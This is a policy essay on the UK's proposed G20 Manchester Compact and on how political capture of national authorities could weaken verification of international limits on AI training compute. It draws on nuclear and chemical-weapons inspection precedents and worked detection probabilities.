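The Manchester Compact is a British plan for an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands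 of bad actors.

The third of these comes closest to oversight, but it concerns developers, and nothing in the announcement would let outsiders check a government's own AI systems. The G20 works by consensus, so both the United States and China would have to accept the text. Its agreements are not legally binding, so either country could later ignore it. The plan is also at an early stage. A shared expectation that independent experts may check developers would still be useful, because a regulator could cite it when a company refused to be checked.

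Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards. This could work sooner than a treaty. But the institute is part of a British ministry, so a country that relied on its tests would have to trust the British government not to interfere. After Iraq, a government with secrets to protect may also ask who the testers share their findings with.

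Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The IAEA is an attractive model because it has a professional staff and a long record of reporting bad news. The reports on Iran by its director general, Rafael Grossi, are blunter than anything the American AI testing centre has published about its own country's models.

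The comparison is limited because an AI agency would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The IAEA's record therefore provides little evidence of whether either country would accept findings against itself.

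The OPCW is a better precedent on this point, since its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared chemical weapons. But the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation or being wrong in public.

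These histories favour several provisions in a treaty on AI. Dismissing the agency's head should require misconduct, a hearing and the votes of two-thirds of all members, with abstentions counted as votes against dismissal. Members should pay fixed dues early, so that a large contributor cannot threaten to pay late. Inspectors should be the agency's own employees, and a government that rejects one should have to accept another with the same skills. The mandate should continue unless members vote to end it, which would have denied Morales his easiest option, declining to renew it. The agency should also publish, on fixed dates, a list of the places it asked to see but could not.

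None of this would force the United States or China to admit an inspector. Technical checks on chips and data centres might reduce how much an agency depends on their permission, but someone would still have to install the equipment, read it and report the results.

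## What political capture would do to the verification of AI agreements

Inspectors and sensors could reveal a great deal about the AI chips a country owns and how it uses them, but their findings are useful only if they reach the other parties to an agreement. A verification regime consists of the institutions and technical methods that the parties use to check each other's compliance. Most recent research on such regimes for AI concerns the methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals but leaves open who would run the checks and how the United States and China would confirm that each other's domestic enforcement was honest. Who runs the checks matters because several methods may depend on the same national authority, and a government that captures that authority can suppress all their results at once.

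### What an agreement might limit

Most proposals limit computing power. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the total number of arithmetic operations roughly indicates how capable the model could be. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a cap on training operations as a substitute for a rule about danger itself, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above a set number of operations. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

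An agreement could also regulate finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. The checks would be much the same, because inspectors would still have to establish which models, data and code ran on which chips.

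In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. They expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

### One check from declaration to response

Suppose a country has promised that nobody there will train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations without international approval, but a company the government favours is preparing to break the limit at an undeclared data centre.

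Baker and colleagues would begin verification by requiring organisations to report which large groups of AI chips they own and what they run on them. A company could leave a site out of its report, and the government could help hide the omission by classifying the site as a military secret.

A national authority then compiles the declarations for the other parties. An honest authority would compare them with customs records, building permits and electricity contracts, and would probably notice the gap, but a captured one can skip the comparison. Nobody has to forge a document, so outsiders would struggle to tell capture from incompetence. The authority could also send its figures late, or send only national totals, which inspectors cannot match to buildings.

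Foreign inspectors visit the sites on the list and may ask to see others. The host government issues their visas, approves each inspector and agrees to the dates of their visits. Iran has used powers like these to tightly restrict inspectors.

Instruments record technical data, such as a data centre's power use, but the host controls the building and its connections, and sometimes the recordings. From February 2021, the IAEA's cameras kept running at some Iranian nuclear sites, but Iran withheld the recordings from the agency. In June 2022, Iran ordered many of the cameras removed.

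Analysts at the international body then decide whether a mismatch is a breach or a mistake. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, a temporary pause in computing and partial penalties. This treats honest mistakes fairly, but a government can stall by answering each request slowly and incompletely. Meanwhile, its diplomats can press the head of the body to call the matter unresolved.

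If the verification body reports a breach, the other governments decide how to respond. They could impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or stop complying themselves. Each of these would hurt them too, so they may prefer to keep the report secret.

The host could defeat the check just by delaying it. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their top speed, would finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. If the host put off an inspection for six weeks, the model would already be trained when the inspectors arrived.

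Baker and colleagues suggest a way to discourage a host government from ignoring breaches on its own territory. The government should normally be the first to discover such a breach, so the other parties could treat its failure to report one as a sign that it was involved. This would give the government a reason to keep its authority honest, but only if it expected someone else to find the breach eventually. If every verification method depends on the captured authority, the government risks little by not reporting.

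### How far each method depends on the host government

Only satellites and foreign intelligence work without the host's permission.

| Method | What the host could refuse | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Ownership and disposal records, and access to count the chips | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| On-site inspection | Visas, entry and particular inspectors | Usable now |
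| Tamper-evident hardware | Installation, maintenance and the transfer of readings | Needs more research and testing |
| Satellite images | Nothing | Usable now for large sites |
| Electricity records | Cooperation from power companies | Usable now, but hard to interpret |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Safe, private contact with staff | Usable quickly, with unknown reliability |
| Foreign intelligence | Nothing | Already in use, with unknown reliability |

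Chip accounting is promising because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and that only three firms make the memory those processors need. An importing country's authority therefore cannot easily hide new chips from inspectors who have the manufacturers' records. An authority would have more control over chips made in its own country, which is a particular problem in China, where companies such as Huawei design their own.

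Older chips are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a government with better sources could probably find more.

On-site inspection is the most established method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Video inspection would need fewer visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection as relatively established and says it intrudes on the host mainly during installation. But a host that no longer wants to be monitored can switch the cameras off.

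Tamper-evident hardware shows when somebody has altered it. Designers could build it into AI chips, or attach separate devices that record power use or the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably get around all of these until researchers solve several open problems. Precise monitoring might also require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the separate devices. They think engineers might design and install them after as little as several months of focused work, but expect new features inside chips to take years.

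Work published since then has not solved this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides trust. This could help confirm what a declared data centre was doing, but not whether an undeclared one exists. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that the technical tools were still not ready. A treaty to pause AI training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut.

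Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites show much fainter signs. Electricity records are limited too, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

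This makes a strict agreement more dependent on host governments than a loose one. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but only about three days to reach 10²⁴. Under the lower limit, a breach could occur at a site too small for satellites to find. Inspectors could still monitor the chips they knew about, but only with the host's cooperation. More efficient training methods would increase this dependence over time, because developers could build a dangerous model with fewer operations and the limit would have to be lowered.

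Inspectors can also learn about violations from people who work on a secret project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, and Baker and colleagues note that such lists leave out builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. The number of people who know about a violation will probably shrink as AI does more of the engineering. Host governments can also frighten potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that whistleblowers don't stand out. These visits would protect a whistleblower's identity better than a telephone line would. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers rewards and asylum. Even with these measures, a government that selects staff for loyalty may still keep its project secret.

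### National accounting in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have relied on national authorities for half a century without simply believing them. Under the IAEA's standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, each government must run a system that accounts for all its nuclear material. Plant operators measure what they hold, and a national authority collects their figures and reports them to the agency. The arithmetic resembles a shop's stock check:

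Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The agreement also requires the agency to make its own measurements and observations. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh containers, and send samples to the agency's own laboratories. The agency compares what one country says it shipped with what another says it received. If a national authority is technically competent, the inspectors may do less work, but they still test its figures.

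The same method would suit chips, which are easier to count than plutonium left in pipes. Suppose a country starts the year with 40,000 advanced chips, imports 15,000, exports 2,000 and scraps 1,000. It should then have 52,000. If inspectors count 47,000, then 5,000 are missing. A captured authority could hide the gap by claiming that owners had scrapped 6,000. To catch this, the agreement could require owners to keep scrapped chips until an inspector had seen them. It could also require exporting countries to report their sales separately, so that the authority could not understate imports.

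Stock checks work only at places that inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected its declared material. The programme's discovery led the agency to seek wider access. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

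Some AI proposals would rely on national bodies more heavily than nuclear safeguards do. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which foreigners check the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which they check only whether a national regulator applies the agreed rules. International oversight of civil aviation and finance is partly indirect. Governments under inspection tend to prefer indirect verification because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets, but it would give a captured regulator far more influence over the result. Nuclear safeguards are a reasonable compromise, in which a national authority collects the data and foreign inspectors test it.

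### How capture changes the chance of detection

The route a finding takes can matter as much as the number of detection methods. Suppose a government breaks an agreement, and three methods each have an independent 50% chance of detecting the breach. There is a 40% chance that the government has captured any given national authority, and a captured authority reports nothing.

If all three methods report through one authority, at least one detects the breach with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The authority passes the finding on with probability 0.6, so the other parties learn of the breach with probability:

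0.875 × 0.6 = 52.5%

If each method has its own authority, and the government captures each one independently, every method has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of delivering a finding. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

Now suppose that two methods share one authority and the third is beyond the host's reach. The two domestic methods together deliver a finding with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the outside method with probability 0.5:

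1 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 72.5%

Moving one method out of the host's reach therefore helps more than creating two extra authorities or adding more methods. A fourth method that reported through the single authority would raise the chance of detecting a breach only from 52.5% to 56.3%, and no number of such methods could raise it above 60%. An outside method would need to detect only about 14% of breaches to help as much as a domestic method that detects half of them.

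The figure of 65.7% is also too optimistic, because the capture of one authority is seldom independent of the capture of the others. The same government may appoint the heads of all three authorities, set their budgets and control the majority that can change their laws. Hungary replaced the heads or members of its data protection, election and broadcasting bodies within a short period. If all three authorities were always captured together, the chance of detection would drop back to 52.5%, the same as with one authority.

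Governments also differ in how likely they are to capture an authority. The 40% could be an average across two equally common kinds of government, one with a 10% chance of capturing each authority and the other with a 70% chance. Three authorities would then detect 61.0% of breaches on average, but only 38.6% under the second kind. A government willing to break an agreement is probably also more willing to capture the authority that could expose it, so the 61.0% average likely overstates the share of real breaches the regime would detect.

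| Arrangement | 40% chance of capture | 70% chance of capture | Certain capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods, one authority | 52.5% | 26.3% | 0% |
| Three methods, three independent authorities | 65.7% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Two methods through one authority, one outside | 72.5% | 61.3% | 50% |

The probabilities are invented, and real methods may fail together. For example, satellites and electricity records could both miss the same small site. But the last column does not depend on the 40%, because once a government has captured all its own authorities, only the outside method is left.

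A verification method can resist tampering by the host government even if the equipment is on its territory. Harack and colleagues describe monitoring equipment that produces a short code for a piece of data, which others can later use to check that the data hasn't changed. The code doesn't reveal the data itself. If the equipment sent these codes directly to several foreign governments, an authority could not later alter the data undetected. The host could cut the connection, but the other parties would notice immediately. The hardware this requires still needs more work.

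They also propose a neutral data centre in a third country, where two rivals could test each other's models and receive only the results. The location matters because a host government can always seize a building by force.

### When rival states check each other

Capture may matter less if each side has a powerful rival watching it. Neither the United States nor China would rely on the other's oversight authority to admit a breach. Both have satellites, spies and a strong motive to expose cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to check on each other.

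Rivals have successfully inspected each other before. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Since the early 1990s, Argentine inspectors have checked Brazil's nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors have checked Argentina's, through an agency the two countries run together. Both countries are also inspected by the IAEA, a neutral body, so they don't rely on each other's inspections alone.

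Intelligence on computing is harder to get. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably and continuously track everything a rival's data centres do, so each side would still need the other's cooperation. That cooperation can end when relations worsen. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

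Other countries may also doubt a rival's accusation, especially if the rival cannot publish its evidence without exposing a source. In 2003 UN inspectors judged Iraq's weapons more accurately than the United States did. A neutral body can therefore protect countries from false accusations as well as expose violations.

Mutual checking fails altogether when both rivals prefer silence. Each may be breaking the agreement in a small way, or fear that a public accusation would force it into sanctions it does not want. Both may also want to reassure everyone else while their companies keep building more powerful models. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere also forbade underground tests from spreading radioactive debris across borders, but American and Soviet tests sometimes did. The two governments exchanged complaints, but each had leaks of its own to explain and neither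 left the treaty. From 1972 they discussed suspected breaches of their missile agreements in a joint commission that could publish its proceedings only if both agreed.

This privacy let the governments settle misunderstandings without a public quarrel. They were also counting mostly their own weapons. A dangerous AI model could harm countries outside the agreement, and if breaches were kept private in the same way, those countries would not know that anyone had found one.

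In the example above, suppose the method beyond the host's reach is a rival's intelligence service. If the rival publishes only half of what it finds, the chance that the rest of the world learns of a breach falls from 72.5% to 58.8%. If it publishes nothing, the chance is 45%, which is lower than if the findings from all three methods went through one doubtful authority.

The contacts between Washington and Beijing so far involve even less checking. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By late November a formal dialogue and an emergency channel were moving forward, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. The channel could help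 in a crisis, but by itself it would carry only what each government chose to disclose. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen cooperation between the two countries, though some of the methods they discuss still need research and testing.

An agreement could make it harder for governments to stay silent together by sending declarations and readings to all members at the same time. Baker and colleagues also mention a national verification office that would hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The United States and China would probably resist sharing declarations and readings widely, since each extra recipient could leak them. Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, would be useful recipients because their companies' records offer an independent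 check on the declarations. But all three depend on the United States for their security, so they may keep quiet if Washington asks them to.
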